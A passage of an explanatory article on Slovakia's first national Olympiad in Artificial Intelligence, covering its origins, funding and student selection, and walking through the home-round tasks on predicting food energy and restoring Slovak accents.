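# Slovakia's first Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

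## What the Slovak AI olympiad is and how it started

The Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (Olympiáda v umelej inteligencii, OAI) is Slovakia's national AI competition for secondary school students. Its first final took place in April 2026 at Pavol Jozef Šafárik University (UPJŠ) in Košice. More than 200 students joined the competition during the school year, according to *Stredoškoláci budú v Košiciach programovať umelú inteligenciu* (2026), a UPJŠ press release from the day before the event opened. In the home round, students worked on published tasks at home or at school and submitted their solutions online. Of the students who joined, 37 solved this round and 24 reached the final.

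Four finalists qualified for the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) in Astana, Kazakhstan, and four others for the European olympiad (EUROAI) in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. These figures come from *Bronz z Astany aj z Cluj-Napoca* (2026) by the National Centre for Digital Transformation of Education (NCDTV), the university centre that ran this pilot year. Slovak students won a bronze medal at each contest.

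*Smernica č. 19/2024 o súťažiach a predmetových olympiádach* (2024), the Slovak education ministry's directive on school competitions, defines the legal category of "subject olympiad". Students enter voluntarily and reach a higher round only by succeeding in the one below. The listed purposes include finding gifted children and supporting Slovak entries in international rounds. Two of the conditions are awkward for an AI contest. A subject olympiad must build on the content of the state curriculum, and only an organisation set up by the ministry may organise one.

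### Training a model instead of writing an algorithm

AI olympiads most closely resemble the older informatics olympiads. Under the 2026 rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants get three tasks on each of two days, with five hours per day. For a programming task, they submit a C++ program, which the grading system runs on hidden test cases with limits on time and memory. Test cases are grouped into subtasks, and the score for a subtask is normally the lowest score on any of its test cases, so one wrong answer can lose all the points for that subtask.

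That is harsh but reasonable, because the task statement defines the correct output for every possible input. For example, if the task is to find the shortest route on a road map, a correct algorithm finds it on any map the organisers choose.

A contestant could write rules by hand to sort messages into Slovak, Czech and Polish: the letter ľ means Slovak, ř means Czech and ł means Polish. These rules fail when somebody types without accents. More rules would help a bit, but nobody can write an exact rule that covers every message.

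The alternative is to start from training data, here a few thousand messages already labelled by language. For each message, the program counts how often each pair of letters occurs. It then calculates a total for each language by multiplying every count by a number and adding the results, and picks the language with the highest total. At first the numbers are arbitrary and the answers are useless. Training goes through the examples repeatedly and shifts the numbers a little each time, so that the total for the right language rises and the others fall. After enough passes, the pair "sz" adds a lot to the Polish total, though no programmer wrote that rule. A program like this, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, is a model.

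A model can do very well on its training messages and badly on new ones because its numbers have come to fit the quirks of those particular messages, which is called overfitting. Organisers guard against it by holding back some examples as test data, which they use only for scoring. The IOI has a similar rule for informatics, where tailoring a solution to the specific test cases counts as cheating if the solution would then solve significantly fewer cases in an equivalent set. Unlike that kind of tailoring, which is deliberate, overfitting in machine learning happens by default unless the contestant takes care to avoid it.

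Since no model gets every message right, the organisers also need some way of telling a good result from a poor one. Suppose that 60% of the test messages are in Slovak. A program that answers "Slovak" every time is then right 60% of the time and has learned nothing. A simple solution like this is the baseline, and its score shows how much a better solution adds. In the contest rules that IOAI (2025) published for its second edition, the baseline earns zero points and everything above it counts on a scale up to 100:

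points = (contestant's result − baseline) / (maximum − baseline) × 100

The maximum is either the best result by any contestant or 90% of the result from the organisers' own near-optimal solution, whichever is higher. The rules include a worked example that fits the message sorter. The baseline gets 60% of answers right, the contestant 85%, the organisers' solution 95% and the best rival 90%. Ninety per cent of 95 is 85.5, which is lower than the rival's 90, so the maximum is 90. The contestant beats the baseline by 25 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the score is 25/30 × 100, or 83.33 points.

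If the best rival had managed only 88%, the same program would have earned 89.29 points. Points at IOAI therefore depend partly on how strong the other contestants are, unlike at an informatics olympiad. The two contests differ even more in how they treat errors. A program that sorted 199 out of 200 messages correctly would probably win at an AI olympiad, but it would normally score zero if each message were a separate test case in one IOI subtask.

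Under the 2025 rules, contestants could use already trained models that came with the installed software, which is usually the sensible way to start on language tasks. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word may be one token and a rare one three or four. Text length is also measured in tokens. IOAI gave contestants a small chatbot model, GPT-4o-mini, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per query, and banned all other AI assistants. A contestant could use an already trained model for the message sorter in two ways. They could train it further on the marked messages, which is called fine-tuning, or give it each message and ask for the language without further training, which is called zero-shot use. Zero-shot use needs no marked examples, but the contestant then depends on what the model learned in its original training.

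A home task from the first IOAI dealt with a language missing from a model's original training. The slides *Medzinárodná olympiáda v umelej inteligencii* (Andrejková and Krivoš-Belluš, 2025) describe the task. A fictional company has built all its products on mBERT, a model trained on text in 101 languages, and a large client now wants support for a language that is not among them. Contestants had to build the best text classifier they could for this language, using mBERT and no other pretrained language encoder. They could train for at most eight hours on one specified type of graphics processor, and the finished classifier had to process any 500 samples in under five minutes. The organisers released the test inputs 48 hours before the deadline. Each team then submitted its predictions, its trained model and working code that others could use to reproduce the training.

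These limits, which would look odd in an informatics task, do much to keep the contest fair. Without them, a team could win by renting more hardware or finding a bigger model that someone else had trained.

The Slovak competition follows the same pattern. Under NIVaM's *Organizačný poriadok súťaže* (2026), the permanent rules for later years, students submit computer programs, which the jury can check with grading software or by running them on test data.

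### Two international olympiads with almost the same name

IOAI began in Bulgaria. In *First International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence Aims to Draw Attention*, a report by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, founders Aleksandar Velinov and Elena Marinova explained that the idea came up in 2023, when Bulgaria hosted the International Linguistics Olympiad. Velinov saw an AI olympiad as a natural extension, because Bulgaria had also hosted the first informatics olympiad in 1989. The founders said they also wanted to strengthen the country's standing as a place where people develop new technology.

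The first International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) took place in Burgas from 9 to 15 August 2024, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories. Like the other international science olympiads, it is meant for the four to six best secondary students from each country. IOAI lists Slovakia's neighbours Hungary and Poland among the founding countries, but not Slovakia itself.

A month after Burgas, a separate competition, the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO), opened in Riyadh. Two research centres under the auspices of UNESCO, IRCAI in Ljubljana and ICAIRE, organised it for 90 students from 25 countries (IRCAI, 2024). The jury assessed how contestants dealt with ethical questions as well as machine learning, robotics and computer vision. The second IAIO took place in Ljubljana in February 2026. IRCAI (2026) announced 102 students from 26 countries before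 the event, but the Ukrainian Federation of Olympiad Programming's *IAIO 2026* later reported 95 students from 24 countries.

IOAI and IAIO have different founders and organisers, and their medals are separate awards. The Slovak olympiad selected students for IOAI and for EUROAI, also known as the Central European Olympiad in AI, whose relationship to the other two contests is less clear. EUROAI's organisers ran it to IAIO standards, according to the Ukrainian Federation of Olympiad Programming's *Європейська ШІ 2026* (2026), while the permanent Slovak rules liken its format to that of IOAI. Both descriptions could be true, since IAIO and IOAI may well share a format. The eight Slovak places were still not all in one system of contests, which matters when comparing results.

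### From a question in April to a launch in September

Slovakia's own efforts go back to the slides with the mBERT task, by Gabriela Andrejková and Rastislav Krivoš-Belluš of the Institute of Informatics at UPJŠ. The slides are dated 28 April 2025, eight months after the first IOAI in Burgas and about three months before the second in Beijing. Most of the presentation explains what IOAI is and what it requires of students. It covers the four areas of the 2025 syllabus: basic skills and classical machine learning, neural networks and deep learning, computer vision, and natural language processing.

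Only the last slide is about Slovakia. On it, Andrejková and Krivoš-Belluš noted that secondary school curricula cover only some of these topics. They asked whether Slovakia wanted to take part and, if so, how to start. They also asked whether the competition should begin under the existing informatics olympiad and how to organise preparation for students across the country.

The mathematics olympiad adds harder problems to what students have learned in years of mathematics lessons, but a Slovak student in 2025 could not count on having learned about neural networks at school. Without a course attached, the contest would mostly have found students who had already taught themselves. The gap in the curriculum also conflicts with the ministry's condition that a subject olympiad build on the state curriculum. The permanent rules therefore present the OAI as a multidisciplinary olympiad, a type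 the directive allows, which draws mainly on informatics and mathematics, both of which schools teach.

Less than five months later, on 17 September 2025, the organisers announced the first national AI olympiad in NCDTV's *Slovenská republika sa po prvýkrát zapája do Medzinárodnej olympiády v umelej inteligencii* (2025). The title, which translates as "The Slovak Republic joins the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence for the first time", reflects the goal of entering the international contest. The national olympiad was the way to choose a team. Registration had opened the day before the announcement and ran for less than a week.

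The launch settled all the questions from April. Slovakia would take part, and teachers and their students would prepare together in an online course. Its four areas came almost word for word from the IOAI syllabus. The contest would run under DiTEdu, a national project for digital education, rather than under the informatics olympiad. This was probably because DiTEdu already had money, staff at UPJŠ and a network of teachers, but it also tied the new contest to a project with an end date.

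The September announcement already included the whole sequence of course, home assignments, training camps, national final and nomination for IOAI. A later UPJŠ notice said the training for students and teachers had led to the olympiad. The training did come first, but this description is a little misleading because the olympiad was already part of the plan. Andrejková stayed with the project throughout. She was a member of its expert committee in September 2025, and by August 2026 NCDTV was quoting her as the olympiad's chair.

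### Who ran the pilot year and who paid for it

According to an April 2026 press release from UPJŠ, DiTEdu organised and paid for the pilot year, and NCDTV carried out the competition with the university's Faculty of Science, which also hosted the opening of the final. The education minister, Tomáš Drucker, gave his patronage.

DiTEdu is a project, and the money it paid comes from European structural funds through the funding programme Program Slovensko, according to UPJŠ's *Národný projekt „Digitálna transformácia vzdelávania a školy“ sa naplno rozbieha* (2024). The grant went to the National Institute of Education and Youth (NIVaM), with UPJŠ, Comenius University in Bratislava and the education ministry as partners. The first activities began in September 2023, and the project is due to end on 31 August 2028.

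The project's partners set up NCDTV inside the two universities to keep supporting schools after the grant ran out. Statements that credit DiTEdu and those that credit NCDTV therefore describe the same arrangement, in which DiTEdu was the source of the budget and NCDTV provided the staff.

A student competition was not an obvious use of the grant. DiTEdu has nine sub-activities, none of which is a contest. Most are aimed at teachers and schools, including training for school digital coordinators, teaching materials, educational research, and a trial of a new informatics-focused programme at ten selected grammar schools. The olympiad fits best under the ninth, which covers popularisation and public awareness. *DiTEdu* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, does link the project to AI teaching, through study materials for new subjects such as neural networks and programming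 languages for AI.

The university also stood to benefit from helping. One declared aim of the olympiad is to draw young people into informatics degrees, and the final brought 24 strong students, all good prospective applicants, to Košice for three days. Before the final, the dean of the Faculty of Science, Roman Soták, pointed out that the faculty had been offering a programme in data analysis and AI for six years.

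The ministry was a partner in the pilot but did not run the contest. Its state secretary, Róbert Zsembera, called AI one of the ministry's priorities. Under the ministry's directive, a university centre like NCDTV cannot organise a subject olympiad, so the permanent rules name NIVaM, the institute that already held the DiTEdu grant, as the organiser.

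## How over 200 students became 24 finalists

Students could enter the pilot year only through their school, and any grammar school or secondary vocational school could take part. Each school had to register at least one informatics teacher, who joined a teachers' club for the olympiad, and at least one student, who signed up through NCDTV's website. Registration ran from Tuesday 16 September to Monday 22 September 2025. NCDTV published its announcement on 17 September, so a school that first learned of the olympiad from it had four working days to find a teacher and a student.

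NCDTV described entry as simple, and it probably was for students with a keen informatics teacher, but a gifted student at a school without one could not enter. The organisers may have found this acceptable because a teacher who has taken the course can prepare new students after the first group leaves, and because most of the DiTEdu grant was for teachers and schools.

### What students learned in the course

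The 96-hour online course for teachers and students began on 28 September and covered four areas. The home-round tasks date from December. Students who wanted to finish the course before starting the tasks had to study for about seven to eleven hours a week on top of normal lessons.

Classical machine learning mostly works on tables, with a row for each example and a column for each measured property. Students learn to choose useful columns, fit a model to some of the rows and check it on the others. For the home-round task on food energy, NIVaM (2025) had students compile a dataset of at least 50 dishes and suggested training on 80% of it, which leaves at least ten dishes to check for overfitting.

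Neural networks consist of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers, adds up the results and, in the simplest version, switches on if the total passes a threshold. VUCAP Challenge's *Rozhodovanie neurónu* (2026), a task from a different contest at UPJŠ, applies this to predicting whether there are tuna in a part of the ocean. Suppose, for simplicity, that tuna stay in water between 18 and 24 °C. A single neuron that receives only the temperature cannot detect this range, because its total either rises or falls as the water gets warmer. It can only pick out water above or below a certain temperature.

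Three neurons can detect whether a temperature is between 18 and 24 °C. The first outputs 1 above 18 °C, and the second outputs 1 above 24 °C. The third subtracts the second's output from the first's, so the result is 1 only between the two temperatures. Deep learning stacks many layers of neurons in this way, and training finds numbers such as the 18 and the 24. Training relies on small changes in these numbers producing small changes in the output, so the neurons can't use a sharp threshold. Students learn how to build such a network, how much to adjust the numbers at each step, and when to stop training before the network overfits.

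In computer vision, a program receives a picture as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each dot. A common type of network slides a small grid of weights across the whole picture, so that an edge or a patch of fur produces the same response wherever it appears. Students learn to train these networks and to cope with poor data. In one task from *Awesome IOAI Tasks*, an online collection of olympiad problems, contestants have to train a classifier from a list of classes and a set of unlabelled pictures, each with only a caption produced by another model. An obvious start is to search the captions for the class names and treat every match as a label. But some captions will be wrong, and others will contain "puppy" where the list has "dog", so much of the work is cleaning up the labels before training.

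For language processing, students learn to split text into tokens, feed them to an already trained model and adapt that model to a new task. In NIVaM's *Diakritika* (2025), a typical problem from the home round, they had to restore the accents in Slovak text. A dictionary is not enough because the same unaccented letters can stand for several words, and only the rest of the sentence shows which one the writer meant.

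### Where the students dropped out

Of the more than 200 students who joined, UPJŠ counted 37 as "solvers" of the home round, and 24 of those reached the final.

In Slovak school contests, a *riešiteľ* (solver) is normally anyone who hands in solutions. A student who also reaches a set score is an *úspešný riešiteľ* (successful solver). Under NIVaM's rules for later years, that score is usually half the points. UPJŠ called the 37 students "solvers", not "successful solvers", so they are most likely all the students who submitted solutions, whatever their score.

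On that reading, only 37 of the more than 200 students who joined submitted anything, which is at most 18.5%. The best 24 of the 37 (65%) went to Košice, and the organisers turned away the other 13 based on their work. At least 164 students had dropped out without submitting anything, and they make up more than nine in ten of those who missed the final.

Some of these 164 students may never have tried the tasks. UPJŠ reported only that the 200 had "joined" the olympiad, which could include students who signed up for the course to learn about AI and never meant to compete. If there were many of them, the submission rate among students who tried a task was well above 18.5%. UPJŠ did not publish how many students started a task.

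It also gave no reason for the drop, though the size of the tasks is a plausible one. The accent task was the third in the set, and a full solution to it alone consisted of three programs, two files of predictions, a file of statistics and written documentation. Time was probably an obstacle, but hardware should not have been much of one, because NIVaM designed the accent task to run on a free online service. Gabriela Andrejková, the olympiad's academic guarantor, said before the final that problems like these had until recently challenged professionals too, and that she was delighted with how well the students had tackled them. Her praise seems fair for the 37, though it is hard to extend to all 200.

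The home round selected mainly for persistence. A student who submitted something had about a two-in-three chance of reaching the final, and the jury's ranking eliminated only the weaker part of a small group. Persistence is a reasonable criterion, because training a model involves many failed attempts. But the organisers learned nothing about most of the students who joined, including any who could have solved a shorter task well.

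NCDTV had also planned two training camps for the best students before the final, but it is unclear whether they took place. In its release before the final, UPJŠ mentioned several months of preparation but no camp. A later UPJŠ notice refers to training for students and their teachers, which may simply mean the online course. If the organisers dropped the camps, one reason might be that there were only 37 solvers, so a camp for the best of them would have brought together much the same people as the final.

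UPJŠ also did not break down its figures by school, region or gender, saying in its release only that the 200 came from all types of secondary school. This gap matters because entry depended on having a willing teacher. The 24 finalists could have come from 20 schools across the country or from a handful with enthusiastic staff. The permanent rules add regional rounds and invite the best students from each region to the final, which should at least make the finalists' geographic spread easier to follow.

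### How other countries select

Some national olympiads start with a much smaller task than a home project. In Portugal, according to ONIA's *National Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 contest was to open with a 45-minute online test, taken at school under a teacher's supervision, that required no programming experience. Students who did well enough would then take a course in Python and data science, and an individual online challenge would decide who went to the final. Ukraine's first round was easier still. A+'s *National AI Olympiad* invited students to join for free at any time between 17 December 2025 and 31 January 2026 and answer multiple-choice questions on basic digital and media literacy.

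Slovakia used the opposite order, with 96 hours of teaching before the first task that counted. A short test first would have given the organisers a result for nearly everyone who joined and let them spend the course on students who had already shown some interest. But a media literacy quiz is a poor guide to who can train a model, and every school that registered in Slovakia got the whole course, regardless of how its students would have scored on a test. That may have mattered more than efficient selection, since the project exists to improve teaching.

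Poland's olympiad, in its third year, also began remotely but had a supervised stage before its final selection. The University of Wrocław's *3rd Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*, an advance notice from March 2026, announced 138 participants at university sites in Kraków, Poznań, Warsaw and Wrocław, who were to work from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. on both days of a weekend. Four universities run the contest jointly, which makes regional sites easier to arrange. The Slovak pilot had one centre, in the east of the country, and went straight from the home round to the final.

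Kazakhstan's first national olympiad, in May 2025, is closer in age to the Slovak one. It brought 40 students to Astana for two five-hour rounds, according to El.kz's *Astana hosts 1st ever Republican Olympiad on AI among schoolchildren* (2025). The Slovak finalists had a single sitting of five and a half hours, so one bad morning could affect their results more. Norway may be the best match, since it is a country of similar size that also entered IOAI for the first time in 2026. Huse (2026) reported in *Norge deltar i KI-olympiade for første gang* that Norway's organisers invited 26 students to a final in Bergen.

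Raw numbers make the Slovak final look small. Relative to population, it was about average for this group:

| Country and year | Stage | Students | Per million inhabitants (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2026 | national final | 24 | 4.4 |
| Norway, 2026 | national final | 26 | 4.6 |
| Kazakhstan, 2025 | national final | 40 | 2.0 |
| Portugal, 2026 | national final, as planned | 50–100 | 4.7–9.3 |
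| Poland, 2026 | regional stage, as expected | 138 | 3.7 |

The Polish figure is for an earlier stage than the others, so Slovakia had more finalists per head than Poland had students at its regional sites. This compares only student numbers. Polish students had won seven individual medals at IOAI in Beijing the year before, when Slovakia did not yet have an olympiad. Organisers also choose how many students to invite to a final, partly based on how many beds and computers they can pay for. The number of students who submit serious work would better measure a contest's reach, but Slovakia is the only one of these five countries with a published figure, which is 37.

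Other countries also hold their training camps at a different point. Kazakhstan invited its 12 strongest finalists to camps and formed its national team from them, and Portugal planned a bootcamp for its top ten in June, after the final. In Britain, eight students spent a weekend in April 2026 at King's College, Cambridge, attending lectures and working through practice papers, according to CHIA (2026), a Cambridge research centre that helped run the camp. Slovakia had planned to hold its two camps before the final, when they could help more students but could not refine the choice of a team. Under the permanent rules, the camp will follow the final, usually with 12 students, and its results will count towards deciding who goes abroad.

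## The home-round task on food energy

In the first task of the home round, students had to write a program that predicts the energy value of a dish from its ingredients and then creates a healthier version. NIVaM's task sheet, *Predikcia energetickej hodnoty jedál a tvorba zdravšej alternatívy pomocou AI*, opens with a story, like the mBERT task from the first IOAI. In the story, social media are full of contradictory diet tips, and obesity keeps rising even though data about food are plentiful. NIVaM blames this on people's inability to analyse the data properly.

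The data came from FoodData Central, a database run by the US Department of Agriculture. NIVaM linked to a release from April 2025 and told students to load three of its tables, which list the foods, the nutrients, and the amount of each nutrient in each food. The organisers put a notebook with the loading code on the school platform Edupage for students who got stuck at this stage.

The program takes a list such as "150 g apples, 30 g lettuce, 50 g bananas" and returns a number of kilocalories. To find the correct answer for a dish, students looked up the energy per 100 g of each ingredient, scaled it to the amount and added up the results. With round figures of 60 kcal for apples, 15 for lettuce and 100 for bananas, the example comes to 90 + 4.5 + 50 = 144.5 kcal.

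NIVaM described this sum as the "true" energy value of the dish. The quotation marks are sensible because the sum ignores cooking and so includes oil that stays behind in the pan.

It also means that students trained a model to estimate a number their own program had just calculated exactly, which nobody would do in practice. Regression, which means predicting a number from measured features, is useful when the number is hard or impossible to get directly, such as next year's harvest. But the food task works well as a first exercise, because students can produce as many correct answers as they like and see exactly how far off their model is.

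### Regression step by step

The work starts with cleaning the data. NIVaM told students to delete foods with missing values, such as calories or protein. If a program reads an empty cell as zero, olive oil with no calorie figure is counted as having no calories, and every dish containing it gets a "true" value that is too low. Mixing units can also cause errors, because an energy value in kilojoules is about 4.2 times the value in kilocalories.

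Each student then had to invent at least 50 dishes of three to ten ingredients and record each dish's ingredients, amounts and calculated energy. A model cannot use a list of ingredients directly, so students had to turn it into columns of numbers, called features. The choice of features probably matters more here than the choice of model.

One option is a feature for each food, containing its amount in grams. Linear regression, the simplest model that NIVaM suggested, multiplies every feature by a number and adds up the results. The true value is calculated the same way, so in principle the regression could recover the calorie table. But 40 training dishes are not enough to determine 100 numbers, one for each of 100 different foods. Countless sets of numbers would fit all 40 dishes perfectly and fail on new ones. A student who built varied dishes from only 15 foods would not have this problem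 and could reduce the error to almost zero.

Another option is to use the total grams of protein, carbohydrate and fat in the dish. Protein and carbohydrate supply about 4 kcal per gram and fat about 9, so fitting the model means estimating only a few numbers, and 40 dishes are plenty for that.

NIVaM itself suggested the food category and the ratios of protein, carbohydrate and fat to calories. The ratios are an odd choice. Doubling a portion doubles its energy but leaves all three ratios unchanged, so on their own they give no information about the size of the meal. Combined with amounts, they determine the calories exactly. A dish with 30 g of protein and 0.05 g of protein per kilocalorie must have 30 / 0.05 = 600 kcal. Practitioners call this leakage, meaning that a feature contains the quantity the model should predict. The error then looks very low, but the model is useless for a dish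 whose calories are not yet known. Linear regression cannot divide one feature by another, but more flexible models can learn to approximate the division.

Next, students set aside a fifth of the dishes as test data, which they had to choose carefully. Someone inventing 50 dishes will be tempted to copy one and add 10 g of rice. If the original ends up in the training data and the copy in the test data, the training data contains almost the exact answer.

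Fitting comes after the split. The simplest model multiplies the weight of a dish by a single number. Two invented training dishes show how that number is chosen: one weighs 200 g and has 310 kcal, and the other weighs 400 g and has 595 kcal. The usual method is to choose the number that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. At 1.4 kcal per gram, the model predicts 280 and 560 kcal, which is 30 and 35 kcal too low, so the sum is 900 + 1,225 = 2,125. At 1.6 kcal per gram, the sum is also 2,125. At 1.5, the predictions are 300 and 600 kcal, and the sum falls to 125, the lowest possible for these two dishes. The fitted model is therefore 1.5 × weight.

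NIVaM required at least two models and gave linear regression, random forests and neural networks as examples. A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts dishes by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dish has more than 20 g of fat, and predicts the average energy of the training dishes that gave the same answers. The forest averages the trees' predictions. It can fit patterns that a straight line cannot, but it never predicts more than the highest value in its training data. For example, a forest trained only on salads would predict no more energy for a plate of goulash with dumplings than for the highest-energy salad it was trained on.

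### Measuring the error

For the test dishes, students had to report measures such as the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE):

MAE = sum of the errors, ignoring plus and minus signs / number of dishes

RMSE = square root of (sum of the squared errors / number of dishes)

Both are in kilocalories, but squaring makes a large error count for much more. The four test dishes below and the two models are invented. Model W, from above, predicts 1.5 × weight. Model F predicts 300 kcal plus 10 kcal for each gram of fat.

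| Invented dish | Weight (g) | Fat (g) | True kcal | Model W | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil stew | 300 | 6 | 440 | 450 | 360 |
| Chicken with rice | 400 | 25 | 620 | 600 | 550 |
| Pasta with tomato sauce | 360 | 15 | 530 | 540 | 450 |
| Muesli with nuts | 200 | 27 | 500 | 300 | 570 |

Model W is off by 10, 20, 10 and 200 kcal, so its MAE is 240 / 4 = 60 kcal. The squared errors add up to 40,600. Their mean is 10,150, and its square root, the RMSE, is about 101 kcal. Model F is off by 80, 70, 80 and 70 kcal, so its MAE is 75 kcal and its RMSE is about 75 kcal.

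Model W therefore has a lower MAE but a higher RMSE than Model F. Its predictions are very close for three dishes but far off for the muesli, which is light but high in energy, while Model F is mediocre on every dish. Which model is better depends on whether one big mistake is worse than several moderate ones, and NIVaM did not tell students which measure to use.

Both models predict poorly, though. Suppose the training dishes averaged 520 kcal. A program that ignored the ingredients and always answered 520 would be off by 80, 100, 10 and 20, giving an MAE of 52.5 and an RMSE of 65, both lower than either model's. NIVaM did not ask for a baseline, so a student could have carefully compared two models and handed them in without noticing that both were less accurate than always guessing the average.

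Students also had to plot the true values against the predicted ones. Perfect predictions lie on a diagonal line, and for Model W the muesli would be a lone dot far from it. With only ten test dishes, this plot is probably more informative than either average. A single error of 200 kcal adds 20 kcal to the MAE of ten dishes, so two students with equally good models could easily report quite different errors.

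### Designing the healthier dish

For the second part, students picked three dishes, either from their own dataset or new ones such as popular Slovak meals. For each dish, they had to produce an alternative with at least 25% fewer calories, less carbohydrate and a higher share of protein. They could swap ingredients, change the amounts or add a protein-rich ingredient, such as tofu or Greek yoghurt. They also had to compare the two versions in a table showing calories, carbohydrate, protein and fat, with the percentage changes.

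The requirement on protein share rules out the laziest solution. Serving three quarters of the same meal cuts calories and carbohydrate by 25% each but leaves the share of protein where it was. (NIVaM did not specify whether it meant the share of the weight or of the calories. For a smaller portion of the same dish, neither changes.)

A solution that takes slightly more effort does work, and finding it requires no AI. The invented chicken with rice could consist of 180 g of chicken, 200 g of boiled rice and 20 g of oil. At roughly 100, 130 and 900 kcal per 100 g, that makes 180 + 260 + 180 = 620 kcal, so the alternative may have at most 465. Reducing the oil to 5 g and the rice to 180 g leaves 459 kcal, which is 26% less. The smaller portion of rice also lowers the carbohydrate, and protein makes up a larger share of the dish, so the new version satisfies all the requirements.

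It is unclear how much AI the task required. In the introduction, NIVaM described a system based on machine learning that suggests the alternative. But the instruction for this part has the Slovak verbs for "design" and "program" side by side, as if an editor had forgotten to delete one of them. A program could find the alternative by search. For each ingredient, it would look up foods in the same category with more protein per calorie, try them in different amounts, and keep the combinations that meet the requirements. The ratios that cause trouble in the first part are useful here because they rank the possible replacements.

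### How prediction errors carry over

A search program needs an energy value for every dish it tries. If these values come from the prediction model, the model's errors affect the menu.

The lighter version of chicken with rice weighs 365 g instead of 400 g, so Model W predicts that its energy drops from 600 to about 548 kcal, a reduction of 9%. The program would reject a dish that actually meets the target, because Model W treats a gram of oil like a gram of rice.

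Model F can make the opposite mistake. Removing all the oil and 10 g of rice and adding 100 g of chicken leaves about 8 g of fat, so the prediction falls 31%, from 550 to 380 kcal. The real value is 280 + 247 = 527 kcal, only 15% below that of the original dish. The new dish has less carbohydrate and a higher share of protein, so it would pass every check in the program but still break the rule on calories.

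Searching makes this worse, because a program that goes through thousands of combinations and keeps those with the lowest predicted energy will tend to pick dishes whose energy the model underestimates. For example, Model F predicts roughly 300 kcal for a kilogram of boiled rice, which has almost no fat, when the real figure is 1,300. The rule on carbohydrate would block that dish, but the search would find others. A model with an average error of 60 kcal on ordinary test dishes may therefore have a larger error on the dish that the search selects.

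Students could avoid this problem by skipping the model and adding up the calories from the database. They had to do this for carbohydrate and protein anyway, since the models in the first part predict only energy. The two halves of the task are more loosely connected than the title suggests, and a careful student would have used the prediction model at most to make a shortlist.

### Why "healthier" is hard to mark

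A jury can measure the error in a predicted number as its distance from the correct answer. It can also check the three requirements for the alternative dish with simple arithmetic, but they are only a rough measure of health because they leave out salt, vitamins and fibre. One of NIVaM's examples of a healthier swap, wholegrain flour for white, mainly adds fibre and saves few calories, so it hardly helps with the 25% target.

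The alternative also didn't have to resemble the original. A bowl of tofu and lettuce could replace dumplings with sheep's cheese and meet every requirement, though few people who wanted dumplings would accept it. The requirements don't rank the alternatives that meet them, and a cut of 50% is not obviously better than one of 30%, especially for a teenager who plays sport every day. If the original contains no carbohydrate, no alternative can pass, because none can have less.

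NIVaM left the marking to human judgement. Each solution got a single mark from 0 to 100, based on the quality of the result, the ingenuity of the solution, and the clarity and usefulness of the student's commentary. NIVaM set no weights for these criteria and no separate points for prediction and for the healthier dish. In the accent task, by contrast, it gave each part its own points and measured accuracy on test data.

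The jury could not have used the reported errors to rank students, because each student tested a model on their own dishes. The energy content of fifty similar salads is easy to predict, so a student who included everything from salad to goulash would have reported a larger error for better work. The jury could have solved this by running every program on the same hidden list of dishes, but the task sheet includes no such test. Such a test would also have needed stricter input rules, because the database contains several varieties of apple and "150 g apples" does not specify which one to use.

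Human marking suits a first task because jurors can reward a student who notices that the ratios leak the answer, or who explains honestly why a model failed, and with 37 solvers the jury could read everything. But a few points that depended on a juror's opinion could separate the last student invited to Košice from the first one left out. Students also had to include their surname in the file name, so jurors knew whose work they were marking unless somebody renamed the files.

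That file was a zip archive of at most 70 MB containing the code for both parts and documentation, either as a separate text or as comments in the code. Students could add other material they thought useful. NIVaM set no limits on computing power or outside data, and the sheet has no rule on AI assistants. In late 2025, a chatbot could have written much of the program and probably a decent commentary, so ingenuity is the hardest criterion to fake and perhaps also the hardest to judge.

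### The missing second task

NIVaM numbered the food task 1 and the accent task 3, which implies a Task 2, but no copy of it or of any task after the third has been found on NIVaM's website or elsewhere. The course is the best clue to Task 2's subject. The food task belongs to classical machine learning and the accent task to language processing, the first and last of the four areas in NCDTV's September announcement. Task 2 was therefore probably about neural networks or computer vision, and an image classification task would have covered both.

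## The home-round task on restoring Slovak accents

In the third task, students wrote programs that put missing accents back into Slovak text. NIVaM introduced it with a story about a student who gets a message from a friend: "Ahoj, mozes mi pozicat poznamky z matiky?" The friend wants to borrow maths notes and has typed "mozes", "pozicat" and "poznamky" instead of "môžeš", "požičať" and "poznámky". Many Slovaks write like this on their phones and understand each other, but translation software may mistranslate the message, and a school magazine would have to correct it before printing it.

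The task is difficult because one unaccented word can stand for several real ones. The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a Slovak research institute, offers a free tool for restoring accents. Its article about the tool, *Diacritics Restorer*, gives the example of "zastavka", which could be "zástavka" (a small flag) or "zastávka" (a bus stop).

In NIVaM's example, "mama ma rada", the middle word can be "má", which together with "rada" means "likes", or "ma", which means "me". "Mama má rada kávu" means "Mum likes coffee", and "Mama ma rada oblieka" means "Mum likes dressing me". Without accents, the first three words of the two sentences are identical. Only the fourth word shows which reading is correct, so a program that reads from left to right and chooses each word's accents immediately has to guess.

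In Slovak, the letters a, l and o each have three forms (a, á and ä, for example) and eleven other letters have two, so there are 972 ways to accent "mama ma rada". A dictionary rules out nearly all of them, including NIVaM's deliberately absurd "mamá mä rada", but it contains both "ma" and "má".

Such words are common. In *Háčkování*, an undated student project from Prague, Macošek counted spellings in Slovak Wikipedia text and discarded the rare ones as probable mistakes. Of the remaining words, 58.4% never took an accent, 18.9% always took the same ones, and 22.7% had more than one spelling. The worst case was "stat", which can be "štát" (state), "stať" (become, with "sa") or "stáť" (stand).

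### Part 1: training data from Wikipedia

Part 1 was worth 30 points. Students had to prepare at least 10,000 pairs of sentences, each consisting of an unaccented sentence and its correct version.

People usually have to write the correct answers in training data by hand. In *TDR*, De Leon, Fermin and colleagues (2026) needed such data for Tagalog, a Philippine language whose writers rarely mark accents. Annotators had to go through 10,065 news articles to mark just 40 ambiguous words, and they found no example of the rarer meaning for eight of them.

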